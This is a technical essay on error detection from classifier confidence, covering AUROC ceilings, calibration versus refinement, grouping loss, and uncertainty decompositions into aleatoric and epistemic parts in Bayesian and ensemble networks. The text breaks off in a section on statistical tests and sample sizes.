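A two-class model with a threshold of 0.5 never has a confidence below 0.5, so it cannot match the ideal model, which gives its mistakes a confidence of 0. This limits how high its AUROC can be. For a given accuracy, the average distance between confidences is largest when every confidence is either 0.5 or 1, because replacing any confidence in between with a mix of 0.5s and 1s that has the same mean never reduces the average distance.

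For the mean to equal a, a share 2a − 1 of the answers must have confidence 1 and a share 2(1 − a) must have confidence 0.5. Two random answers then differ by 0.5 or not at all, and their average distance is 2(2a − 1)(1 − a). Putting this into the formula gives

highest AUROC = 1/2 + (2a − 1)/(2a) = 1.5 − 1/(2a)

At 90% accuracy, the ceiling is 0.944. Of 1,000 answers, 800 would have confidence 1 and all be right, while the other 200 would have confidence 0.5 and half would be wrong. Each mistake would then rank below 800 of the 900 right answers and tie with the other 100. Counting each tie as half gives (800 + 50)/900, or 0.944.

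With more classes, the lowest possible confidence m is 1 divided by the number of classes, and the same argument gives 1/2 + (a − m)/(2a(1 − m)).

| Accuracy | Ceiling, two classes | Ceiling, three classes | Ceiling, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.963 |
| 0.7 | 0.786 | 0.893 | 0.976 |
| 0.8 | 0.875 | 0.938 | 0.986 |
| 0.9 | 0.944 | 0.972 | 0.994 |
| 0.95 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.997 |

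An error-detection AUROC of 0.8 is therefore close to the best possible for a two-class model with 75% accuracy (ceiling 0.833), but well below the ceiling for one with 95% accuracy. The number of classes matters just as much, so comparing an AUROC from a cancer test with one from a ten-class image benchmark makes little sense. The ceiling also applies within a predicted class if a is the share of that class's answers that are right. In the 1,000-case example, the positive answers have an AUROC of 0.66 against a ceiling of 0.79.

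If a two-class model is calibrated and uses a threshold of 0.5, at least half the answers in any group selected by confidence should be right, because every answer has a confidence of at least 0.5. Someone who wants to find 100 mistakes by rechecking low-confidence answers should therefore expect to recheck at least 200.

This rule does not hold in three situations:

- **Other thresholds.** At the 10% threshold for the ovarian tumour model ADNEX, 85% of the positives with p = 0.15 are false if the model is calibrated. Reversing them would raise accuracy, but doctors would miss more cancers.
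- **Miscalibration.** A model may be wrong more often than right at a confidence of 0.6. When the KSTAR network warned of a plasma disruption with p between 0.5 and 0.75, only about 23% of its alarms were right, whereas a calibrated network would have been right in 50% to 75% of them.
- **More than two classes.** Oberman and colleagues sorted the answers of an image classifier with 1,000 classes into equal groups by confidence. In the lowest group only 21% were right. Reversing the answers is no help here, because it leaves 999 other classes to choose from.

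Mild miscalibration is not enough to push the error-detection AUROC above the ceiling. Apart from chance results in a small test set, a two-class model can exceed it only by being wrong more than half the time at some level of confidence. An AUROC above the ceiling is therefore a sign of a correctable fault. For example, if a model is right in all 900 of its answers at 0.9 confidence and wrong in all 100 of its answers at 0.6, its AUROC is 1, but reversing those 100 answers would make it right every time.

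### Calibration and refinement

In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy separated calibration from the ability to tell rainy days from dry ones by splitting up the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened. The statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg developed the idea in 1983 and called this ability refinement. One calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if adding random noise to the first one's forecasts could produce the second one's.

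For confidence, what happens is that an answer turns out right (1) or wrong (0). Oberman and colleagues write the split as

Brier score = a(1 − a) − resolution + calibration error

The first term depends only on accuracy. Resolution is the variance of accuracy across confidence levels, and calibration error is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each level. The calibration error usually reported in machine learning averages the absolute gap instead. In the 1,000-case example, the three terms are 0.144, 0.022 and 0, and the Brier score is 0.123. The model that always gives 0.8 has a resolution of zero. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (Gruber, 2024) extends this kind of split to predictions other than classes.

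In a calibrated model, the mean confidence of right answers exceeds that of mistakes by exactly the resolution divided by a(1 − a). In the example, this difference is 0.022/0.144, or 0.15, which matches the two means of 0.85 and 0.70. The AUROC and the difference in means therefore both measure how far the confidences spread, but the AUROC uses absolute distances and the difference in means uses squared ones.

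The two measures can disagree about which model is better. Take two calibrated models, each with 200 mistakes in 1,000 answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidences | 500 at 0.94, 500 at 0.66 | 800 at 0.875, 200 at 0.5 |
| Error-detection AUROC | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Resolution | 0.0196 | 0.0225 |
| Mistakes found by rechecking the 200 least confident answers | 68 | 100 |
| Mistakes found by rechecking the 500 least confident answers | 170 | about 138 |

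Model A has the higher AUROC, but a clinic that can recheck only 200 answers would do better with model B. Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, study this situation for predictions of averages in general. They use the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unequal incomes are, to show how unequal a model's predictions are. If the curves of two calibrated models don't cross, the model with the more unequal predictions is at least as good under every suitable measure of loss. The curves of models A and B do cross, and Delong and Wüthrich say that curves that never cross are very rare in practice. They recommend comparing models by Murphy's terms, because with measures such as the AUROC, each model is in effect scored by a different standard.

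Wu and Lee (2014), in *Alternative Performance Measures for Prediction Models*, found a similar disagreement when they simulated a disease risk model and added one of two new markers. The first marker was equally informative for everyone, while the second was informative mainly for patients in the grey zone, for whom the original model gave little information beyond the average risk. The AUROC for separating patients with the disease from those without it was almost the same with either marker (0.841 and 0.844). A rescaled Brier score, which for a calibrated model equals the resolution divided by its maximum, distinguished the markers somewhat better (0.344 and 0.363). Neither measure replaces counting the mistakes a user would find in the number of cases they can recheck.

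Poor refinement is also harder to repair than poor calibration. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) points out that recalibration cannot improve discrimination if it keeps the probabilities in the same order. In its comparison of classifiers, support vector machines ranked second for calibration but between 15th and 17th for separating the classes.

### Grouping loss

A calibrated model can lack refinement because the cases are unpredictable, or because it gives the same confidence to cases it could have told apart. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) illustrates the second cause with patients to whom a calibrated model gives a cancer risk of 0.6. Suppose 60 out of 100 such patients have cancer, as the model predicts. The group might still consist of 50 patients who all have cancer and 50 of whom only ten do.

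At a threshold of 0.5, the model classifies all 100 as positive with the same confidence and is right 60 times. A model that separated the two subgroups would classify the first 50 as positive with confidence 1 and the other 50 as negative with confidence 0.8. Both models are calibrated, but the second would be right 90 times, and all ten of its mistakes would be at the lower confidence.

The loss from treating such different cases alike is called grouping loss. Let Q be the true probability that an answer is right, given everything in the input. For squared error, the grouping loss is the average variance of Q among answers with the same confidence. The Brier score of a calibrated model is then the sum of two parts:

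E[C(1 − C)] = E[Q(1 − Q)] + E[Var(Q | C)]

The first part is irreducible, because even a model that predicted Q exactly would have it. The second part is the grouping loss. For the 100 patients, the total is 0.24, of which 0.08 is irreducible and 0.16 is grouping loss. Two thirds of the squared error comes from putting the two subgroups together.

Grouping loss can reduce separation without reducing accuracy. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.7 to a group of answers, half of which have a true probability of being correct of 0.6 and half of 0.8. Knowing the true probabilities wouldn't change any of these answers, but it would raise the AUROC within the group from 0.5 to 0.62.

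Q is unknown in practice, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They sort a network's answers into bins by confidence, then use a decision tree to divide each bin into regions of inputs that the network's second-to-last layer represents similarly. They compare the regions' accuracy on data the tree has not seen, and correct for differences due to chance or bin width. If the network is right 60% of the time in one region of the 0.7 bin and 80% of the time in another, it has grouping loss.

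They applied this method to 15 image classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, they found little or no grouping loss. On 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same kinds of objects, most of the networks had substantial grouping loss. One of them, ConvNeXt, was well calibrated on these images after recalibration, but strongly overconfident for some and underconfident for others. A language model that matched questions to topics had grouping loss on five topics that were not in its training data, but no detectable grouping loss on five topics that were.

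Because the method gives only a lower bound, a result near zero may mean that the tree missed the relevant subgroups. The positive results show that some networks have already computed information that could help their confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. Recalibration cannot recover this information, because it adjusts all answers with the same confidence in the same way. Another measure of uncertainty might recover it if that measure differs between the subgroups.

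### A test on Indonesian regional languages

*Does System One Transfer?* (Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration and error ranking on the same texts. The study tested Jev, a commercial model that picks one label from a fixed list and gives a probability for each label. Jev is not a Bayesian model, but the mathematics of calibrated confidence does not depend on how a model produces its probabilities.

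The researchers used three sets of parallel sentences to compare languages on the same content. The first has 400 test sentences in each of 12 languages (ten regional languages, Indonesian and English), with three sentiment labels. The other two cover seven regional languages. One has 1,200 sentences per language with two sentiment labels, and the other has 1,000 per language with five emotion labels. For these two, the researchers used the original Indonesian sentences as the reference.

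Before opening the test data, they registered predictions that Jev's calibration error would be higher in the regional languages than in Indonesian, and that its confidence would rank its errors less well. They measured ranking by the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). To compute it, they sorted the answers from most to least confident, calculated the error rate for the first answer, the first two, the first three and so on, and averaged these rates. A lower AURC is better. The table shows the values for the regional languages minus those for Indonesian, with 95% confidence intervals.

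| Test set | Difference in calibration error | Difference in AURC |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 12 languages | −0.036 (−0.054 to −0.018) | 0.058 (0.035 to 0.066) |
| Sentiment, 7 languages | −0.020 (−0.037 to −0.010) | 0.039 (0.030 to 0.047) |
| Emotion, 7 languages | 0.010 (−0.013 to 0.024) | 0.090 (0.076 to 0.105) |

The first prediction failed. Calibration error was lower in the regional languages on both sentiment sets and did not differ clearly on the emotion set, because Jev's confidence fell by roughly as much as its accuracy. The second prediction held on all three sets. Fadli and colleagues conclude that Jev's probabilities remain calibrated on average in the regional languages but separate right answers from wrong ones less well.

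The evidence for the first half of this conclusion is stronger than for the second, because the AURC depends on accuracy as well as ranking. *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring* (2024) contains a proof that separates the two for a version of the area that gives more weight to high coverage. With an error rate e, this version equals

e² + 2e(1 − e)(1 − AUROC)

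If the AUROC stays at 0.8 while the error rate rises from 15% to 25%, the area grows from 0.074 to 0.138. This increase of 0.064 is about as large as the differences in the Indonesian study, although the ranking has not changed. Jev did make more mistakes in the regional languages. In a related test with differently worded questions, giving it the Indonesian version of a sentence raised accuracy in every language, by 0.5 to 37.2 percentage points.

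Fadli and colleagues make the same reservation when they compare Jev with larger language models, whose lower AURC they attribute partly to higher accuracy. They do not make it when they compare languages. They also did not measure the error-detection AUROC, which would have shown how much of the increase comes from worse ranking. They have released all of Jev's predictions, so other researchers can calculate this AUROC for each language.

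## Which measure of uncertainty should be tested?

Recalibration cannot separate answers that share the same confidence, but a Bayesian neural network provides other measures of uncertainty. Besides averaging the sampled networks' answers, the user can measure how uncertain each network's answer is and how much the answers differ. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared up to fourteen ways of turning the sampled answers into a single score for detecting errors, most of them variants of five measures.

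### Five measures

Suppose S sampled networks give the positive class the probabilities p₁, …, p_S, with mean p. Four of the measures follow from these numbers and the entropy of a two-class prediction, in bits:

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and it reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5.

| Measure | Formula for two classes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
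| Maximum probability | max(p, 1 − p) | Confidence at a threshold of 0.5 |
| Predictive entropy | h(p) | Uncertainty of the averaged prediction |
| Expected entropy | (1/S) Σ h(pₛ) | Average uncertainty of the single networks |
| Mutual information | h(p) − (1/S) Σ h(pₛ) | Disagreement between networks, in bits |
| Variance | (1/S) Σ (pₛ − p)² | Disagreement between networks, as a squared distance |

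With more than two classes, h becomes −Σ p_c log₂ p_c, summed over the classes, and the variance is often replaced by the average variance of the class probabilities. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes mutual information as how much knowing the model's parameters would reduce uncertainty about the label.

Four cases with two sampled networks each show how the measures differ.

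| Case | Sampled p | Mean p | Confidence | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.01, 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.005 |

Cases A and B have the same mean, and therefore the same confidence and predictive entropy. In case A both networks assign equal probabilities to the classes, and the mutual information is zero. In case B each network assigns a fairly high probability to a different class, and the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

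With two classes and a decision threshold of 0.5, confidence and predictive entropy rank cases identically, because both depend only on how far the predicted probability is from 0.5, and entropy falls as confidence rises. Their error-detection AUROCs are therefore equal, so reporting both adds no information. With three classes, the rankings can differ. The prediction (0.55, 0.225, 0.225) has higher confidence than (0.5, 0.5, 0) but also higher entropy, 1.44 bits compared with 1 bit.

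Mutual information and variance can rank cases differently from confidence and from each other. Case D is the least uncertain of the four by confidence, but more uncertain than A or C by mutual information. Variance ranks D as less uncertain than C because it depends only on how far apart the probabilities are, while mutual information gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1.

Many researchers read these quantities as two kinds of uncertainty that add up to a total. Expected entropy stands for aleatoric uncertainty, which remains because the input does not determine the label. Mutual information stands for epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's limited knowledge. Variance allows a similar split, which *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) prefers:

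p(1 − p) = (1/S) Σ pₛ(1 − pₛ) + variance

For case B, this gives 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16.

### Mistakes without disagreement

Case A shows the danger of testing only a measure of epistemic uncertainty. If p is calibrated, half the answers to such cases are wrong, but the cases have zero mutual information and variance, the same as a case that every network classifies with certainty. A blurred scan that fits two diagnoses equally well can cause such mistakes, which more training data would not prevent.

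In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the distinction with a weather forecaster. The forecaster may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may have a best estimate of 20% based on little data. Someone betting on whether it will rain would expect to lose more often in the first case, even though the forecaster knows more about the chance of rain. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant to an agent that has to make a prediction.

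In probability theory, mutual information adds nothing to confidence as a predictor of mistakes if the prior and the model are right and the posterior is exact. An answer with confidence 0.7 then has a 30% chance of being wrong whether or not the sampled networks agree, because confidence is averaged over those networks and already includes their disagreement. Mutual information can add something when the probabilities are off, for example because the approximation to the posterior is poor. The probabilities of real networks are often off, so the question needs an experiment.

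The choice of measure also depends on the decision being made. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that this choice need not be arbitrary. Once a loss is assigned to each kind of mistake, the measure is the expected loss of the best available decision. Squared-error loss gives variance, and logarithmic loss gives entropy. If every wrong classification has the same loss, the measure is 1 minus the maximum probability, so confidence is the natural measure to use when counting mistakes.

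The appropriate measure of uncertainty changes when one kind of error is worse than the other. The 10% threshold for the ovarian tumour model ADNEX implies that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If p is the predicted probability of cancer and a false alarm has a loss of 1, the expected loss is 1 − p for a positive classification and 9p for a negative one, and it peaks at the threshold. Predictive entropy peaks at p = 0.5, so ranking by entropy would put a positive with p = 0.5 as more doubtful than one with p = 0.15, even though the second is much more likely to be a false alarm.

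Without labels, no summary of the samples can reveal a mistake that all the sampled networks share, and this limits all five measures. If every network gives the wrong class a probability of 0.99, confidence is high and the networks don't disagree. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) splits a model's risk into variance, a generalised entropy and a bias term, and only the bias term compares the model with something outside it.

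### Which measure tracks mistakes?

Mucsányi and colleagues tested how well each measure ranked a classifier's right answers above its wrong ones on ImageNet. The measures of disagreement were among the worst for deep ensembles, but they did as well as measures of total uncertainty for HET-XL, a network that outputs a normal distribution over its internal features for each image. Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that users should choose a measure by its performance rather than by intuition. This choice requires separate labelled data, because the best of fourteen measures on a test set will tend to look better there than it is.

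In *Looking at the posterior*, Linander, Balabanov and colleagues (2022) trained ensembles of three types of network on handwritten digits and on grey versions of images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then changed up to 27% of the pixels to black or white and plotted accuracy against predictive entropy and mutual information together.

On the photographs, the accuracy of the simplest, fully connected network mainly followed predictive entropy. The accuracy of a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, followed both measures about equally. The accuracy of an attention-based network rose as mutual information fell, but it did not track predictive entropy among images with the same mutual information. On the digits, however, the accuracy of the fully connected network followed mutual information more closely.

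Linander and colleagues turned this finding into a method. They divided predictive entropy and mutual information into a 16 × 16 grid and used 10,000 labelled photographs to estimate the accuracy in each cell. Using the grid to choose which new images to label for training yielded more useful images than using either measure alone. They concede that the comparison may be unfair, because only the grid method used those 10,000 labels. But the grid is easy to copy for predicting mistakes, and it directly shows whether mutual information helps predict them among answers with similar entropy.

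These plots pool clean and corrupted images. A measure may look good on such a mixture because it detects corruption, which makes mistakes more common. It may do less well on the ordinary cases a clinic sees.

### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be told apart?

Mucsányi and colleagues found that expected entropy and mutual information usually rank images by uncertainty in a similar order, which suggests that the two measures capture much the same thing. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between them was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods that produce a spread of predictions. (A rank correlation of 1 means that both put the images in the same order.) On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

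Some correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates is expected, since ambiguous images may also be rare in the training data. To estimate how much, Mucsányi and colleagues replaced the model's aleatoric estimate with the disagreement among people who labelled the same images. The correlation with the model's epistemic estimate then fell to 0.45 or less on ImageNet. They therefore attribute most of the correlation between the model's two estimates to the formulas.

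Part of the overlap is arithmetic, because mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy and a confident answer has low predictive entropy. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, show that the maximum is even lower for small ensembles. Suppose the mean probability of the positive class is 0.05. With an unlimited number of sampled networks, 5% could be certain of the positive class and the rest certain of the negative one, which gives a mutual information of 0.29 bits. With five networks, the maximum is 0.12 bits, reached when one network gives the positive class a probability of 0.25 and the other four give it 0.

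For two classes, their result implies that mutual information must be smaller than expected entropy whenever five networks have a joint confidence above about 0.93. With 100 samples, this is guaranteed only above about 0.9997. An ensemble of five can therefore show little disagreement about its most confident answers, which include the mistakes that are hardest to catch. In the experiments of Christensen and colleagues, the epistemic share of total uncertainty grew with the number of networks and shrank as the networks got larger and more confident, to about 20% for the largest.

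Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics of these measures but doubt that mutual information measures ignorance. Suppose a model has no information about a case and treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Its mutual information is 0.28 bits and its expected entropy 0.72 bits, so the formulas count most of its ignorance as aleatoric. A model that has narrowed p to exactly 0 or exactly 1, each equally likely, has more information, but its mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum. These examples suggest that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses.

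They also point out that an even spread of p from 0.3 to 0.7 has a mutual information of 0.04, while an equally wide spread from 0.45 to 0.85 has 0.08. Variance avoids this inconsistency, since it is 0.013 for both. For two classes, the variance split doesn't avoid the problem with complete ignorance, although *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* states that it does. The variance is 0.083 when every p is equally plausible and 0.25 when p is either 0 or 1.

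Wimmer and colleagues trained models on 1% to 100% of the available data. More data should not reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but expected entropy, which is meant to measure it, started high and fell in three of four setups. When they shrank images to 3 × 3 pixels and smaller, accuracy fell sharply and expected entropy rose, while mutual information, which is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, stayed very low in most setups. The exception was a Laplace approximation on handwritten digits, where mutual information made up more of the uncertainty.

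Other critics question the textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part of uncertainty that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that mutual information has two parts, one that more of the same data removes and one that only a richer kind of data removes. For instance, if two diseases produce identical scans, a million more scans will not show which one a patient has, but a blood test might.

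That example also shows why Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention. The same variation can count as either, depending on the model and the features it receives. Linander and colleagues saw this on their unaltered photographs. Their fully connected network was right 45% of the time and their convolutional network 75%, yet the fully connected network had half the mutual information (0.07 against 0.14). Low mutual information did not indicate a good model here, because the fully connected network's members gave similarly uncertain predictions for images that the convolutional network could classify.

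*Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single probability distribution cannot fully express ignorance, and recommends models that output sets or intervals of probabilities. Such a model could give a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 without specifying which values in that range are more plausible.

### The case for the decomposition

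The defence of mutual information and variance starts from the fact that each exactly equals the extra loss a Bayesian model expects from not knowing the true probabilities, under logarithmic loss and squared error respectively. Decision theorists call this extra loss regret. Suppose that in case B the true probability of the positive class is either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal chances. A model that predicts 0.5 has an expected logarithmic loss of 1 bit, while a model that knew the true probability would have 0.47. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the mutual information. With squared error the difference is 0.16, which is the variance.

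In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (July 2026), Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues built an evaluation on this idea. Regret normally can't be measured, because a test set has one label per case and the true probabilities are unknown. They used image collections in which many people had labelled each picture, and treated the distribution of votes as the true probabilities. One collection, CIFAR-10H, has about fifty votes for each of 10,000 photographs. Eight smaller collections cover subjects such as plankton and microscopy, and a tenth has guesses of people's ages.

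Suppose 60% of voters see a cat in a picture and 40% see a dog. A classifier that answers "cat" disagrees with 40% of the votes, but its regret is zero because no answer would match more votes. A classifier that answers "dog" disagrees with 60%, so its regret is 20 percentage points. A good epistemic measure should flag the second classifier, but a user who wants to avoid mistakes should be wary of both.

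The researchers compared fourteen methods, including dropout, deep ensembles and a last-layer Laplace approximation. They ranked the methods by how well their epistemic estimates identified regret, and then by their performance on three tasks that other studies use as substitutes. These tasks are detecting unfamiliar inputs, choosing new images to label, and selective prediction, in which the model declines to answer its most uncertain cases. The table shows the rank correlations between the regret ranking and the other rankings, mostly using logarithmic loss.

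| Compared with the ranking by regret | CIFAR-10H | Eight smaller collections (median) | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | 0.18 and 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.64 and 0.47 |
| Choosing images to label | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |

(Where a cell has two values, the first is for inputs similar to the training images and the second for very different ones. The medians leave out three collections on which the regret ranking was unstable.)

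A method that recognises unfamiliar images well may therefore be poor at recognising its own avoidable errors. For error detection, the theory in the study matters more than the rankings. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best score for limiting loss, regret or both is a weighted sum of the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties. The best score is total uncertainty, with equal weights, if the aim is to limit only loss, and epistemic uncertainty alone if the aim is to limit only regret.

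The two scores often gave nearly the same order. On CIFAR-10H, regret made up 69% of the loss, and the rank correlation between loss and regret across images was 0.99. In such cases an epistemic measure can rank mistakes well even though it ignores ambiguity. The orders agreed less when the researchers trained networks on the full distribution of votes. Across the smaller collections, regret's median share of the loss fell from 59% to 37%, and its correlation with the loss fell from 0.95 to 0.76. On one collection, the correlation between ranking methods by regret and ranking them by selective prediction fell from 0.98 to 0.25. As a model improves, a larger share of its remaining mistakes comes from ambiguous inputs, so measures of disagreement become less suited to finding them.

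The study also answers the objection about correlated estimates. On CIFAR-10H, the true aleatoric and epistemic parts had a correlation of 0.87, so accurate estimates of them should be strongly correlated too. Mucsányi and colleagues had found a correlation of at most 0.39 on CIFAR-10 when they used human votes for the aleatoric part. However, they defined the epistemic part as the disagreement among a model's own samples, whereas regret also includes errors that all the samples share. How much correlation to expect therefore depends partly on how one defines the epistemic part.

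This defence does not show that current methods separate the two parts well. On the two collections where loss and regret differed clearly, the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates was only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal than its best single estimate. This result is less encouraging than the one from Linander and colleagues' grid, perhaps because a grid can capture patterns that a weighted sum cannot. The votes are also an imperfect stand-in for the truth, since fifty people can share a misconception.

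Mutual information has a stronger record in choosing new training data, the purpose for which researchers first proposed it. In experiments by Bickford Smith and colleagues, choosing data by mutual information gave better data than choosing by predictive entropy, even though mutual information was often a worse estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove. They suggest that mutual information tracks what the model would learn from the next label.

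For error detection, confidence should be the main measure. A study of a Bayesian neural network should add either mutual information or variance, which measure how much the network's sampled predictions disagree. The useful comparison is between correct and mistaken classifications with the same predicted class and similar confidence. If disagreement is no higher for the mistakes, it doesn't help detect errors beyond what confidence already does, and the extra samples have at most improved the average prediction.

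### What a graphical Bayesian network offers

A graphical Bayesian network normally gives one probability for each class and no samples. Confidence and entropy are both calculated from these probabilities, and with two classes and a threshold of 0.5 they rank cases identically, so there is only one signal to test. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that a model that gives a single distribution treats it as exactly known, so its epistemic uncertainty is zero by construction. For example, the 52.1% that the liver cancer network gave a high-risk patient would look the same whether the relevant table entries came from five patients or 500.

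The user can obtain a spread of predicted probabilities by treating the tables as uncertain. Suppose 4 of 10 patients with a certain combination of values had the disease. With a flat prior, Bayes' rule gives a distribution for that table entry with a standard deviation of 0.14. For 400 of 1,000 patients, the standard deviation is 0.015, although the observed frequency is still 40%. The user can draw a complete set of tables from such distributions, compute the patient's probability of disease, and repeat this 100 times. The resulting probabilities serve as p₁, …, p_S in the formulas for mutual information and variance. Their spread reflects how few records each table is based on, but not the possibility that an arrow in the graph is missing or wrong. Including that possibility would require sampling different graphs.

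## Which statistics test separation, and how many errors do they need?

A test set is a sample of possible cases, so the confidence of a model's right and wrong answers will differ somewhat by chance. The size this difference can reach depends mostly on the number of mistakes in the sample, and an accurate model makes few.

### The steps of a test

A sound test goes through these steps in order:

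1. Before looking at the test labels, fix the decision threshold and the measure of uncertainty, and write down what result would count as useful separation.
2. Use cases that nobody used to train the network, choose its threshold or recalibrate it. If a patient supplied several cases, keep all of them out of the training data.
3. Divide the answers by predicted class, and compare right answers with mistakes within each class.
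4. For each class, report the AUROC, its 95% interval and the number of mistakes.
5. Report calibration as a separate result.

The first step matters because an analyst who tries enough comparisons will find a difference by luck. Three measures of uncertainty, two predicted classes and four test sets make 24 comparisons. If confidence carried no information, about one of them would still have a p-value below 0.05. The Holm correction allows for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/24, the next smallest with 0.05/23 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold.

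A criterion fixed in advance also guards against the opposite mistake of taking a non-significant result as proof that a signal is useless. An earlier study of language models measured how far a model's uncertainty about its answer fell as it reasoned. On 300 school maths problems, the size of the fall had a rank correlation of −0.06 with correctness (p = 0.31), and the study concluded that it does not predict correctness. Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, retested this with four models on two sets of maths problems. Before the main runs, Cochran registered a plan to count only a correlation between −0.10 and 0.10 as negligible. Two of the eight combinations of model and problem set met this criterion, and another had a correlation of 0.41.

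### AUROC and the Mann–Whitney test

The AUROC measures the size of the separation, and the Mann–Whitney test (also known as the Wilcoxon rank-sum test) tests its significance by examining whether the values in one group tend to exceed those in another. The test uses U, the same count of pairs as the AUROC. Dividing U by the total number of pairs gives the AUROC.

*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explained this identity to radiologists using the CT scans of 109 neurological patients. A reader had rated each scan from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). Pairing each of the 58 normal scans with each of the 51 abnormal ones gives 2,958 pairs. The abnormal scan had the higher rating in 2,642 of them, counting each tie as half, so the area was 0.893.

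Among the positive answers in the 1,000-case example, U is 12,450 out of 18,900 pairs, which gives the AUROC of 0.66. If p carried no information, U would average 9,450, and chance would produce a U this far from that average about once in ten million tests. This is very strong evidence that the AUROC is above 0.5, but it doesn't show whether 0.66 is high enough to be useful.

With more data, a difference too small to be useful can still give a tiny p-value. Suppose a model gives 100,000 answers, 10,000 of them wrong, and the AUROC is 0.51. The Mann–Whitney test gives p = 0.001. But if the confidences of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, rechecking the 10,000 least confident answers would find about 1,060 mistakes, compared with about 1,000 for 10,000 answers chosen at random. The p-value only concerns the hypothesis that there is no difference, and with a large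 enough sample the test will reject that hypothesis if there is any real difference, however small. The AUROC and its interval are therefore the main result, though Van Calster and colleagues point out that no AUROC value can mark a model as useful, because the measure ignores how serious different mistakes are.

The usual Mann–Whitney p-value assumes that, without separation, correct and mistaken classifications would have the same distribution of confidence. The Brunner–Munzel test doesn't need that assumption, so it is safer when confidence varies more among mistakes than among correct classifications.

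### Two other tests

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest vertical distance between the cumulative curves of two groups. On the ROC curve, it is the largest difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates (*LxCIM*, 2025). For the positive answers in the example, the statistic is 0.32, the gap found earlier between the curves for true and false positives at p = 0.9.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic can reveal differences that the AUROC misses. Suppose all right answers have a confidence of 0.75, while half the mistakes have 0.6 and half have 0.9. The AUROC is 0.5, because right answers rank above half the mistakes and below the other half. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is also 0.5, but on its scale 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation. A user who rechecked the answers at 0.6 would find half the mistakes without rechecking any right answers.

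However, the largest gap is always above zero, even if confidence is unrelated to correctness. With 20 mistakes and 180 right answers, chance alone produces a gap of about 0.2 on average. The statistic also has no direction, so a large value might mean that the mistakes had higher confidence than the right answers.

Standard p-values for this test assume that no two cases have the same confidence. The averaged outputs of a Bayesian neural network rarely tie, but a graphical Bayesian network gives the same probability to all patients with the same observed values. A permutation test works in both situations. Within one predicted class, it keeps the confidences fixed, shuffles the labels "right" and "wrong" among the answers, and recomputes the statistic, many times over. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a statistic at least as large as the real one. *Deep learning predicts cardiovascular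 disease risks from lung cancer screening* used 10,000 random resamplings, which a modern computer can do in seconds.

### The number of mistakes sets the precision

Hanley and McNeil also gave a formula for the standard error of an AUROC, so researchers can work out how many cases they need before collecting any. For n mistakes, m right answers and an AUROC of A,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (m − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (nm)

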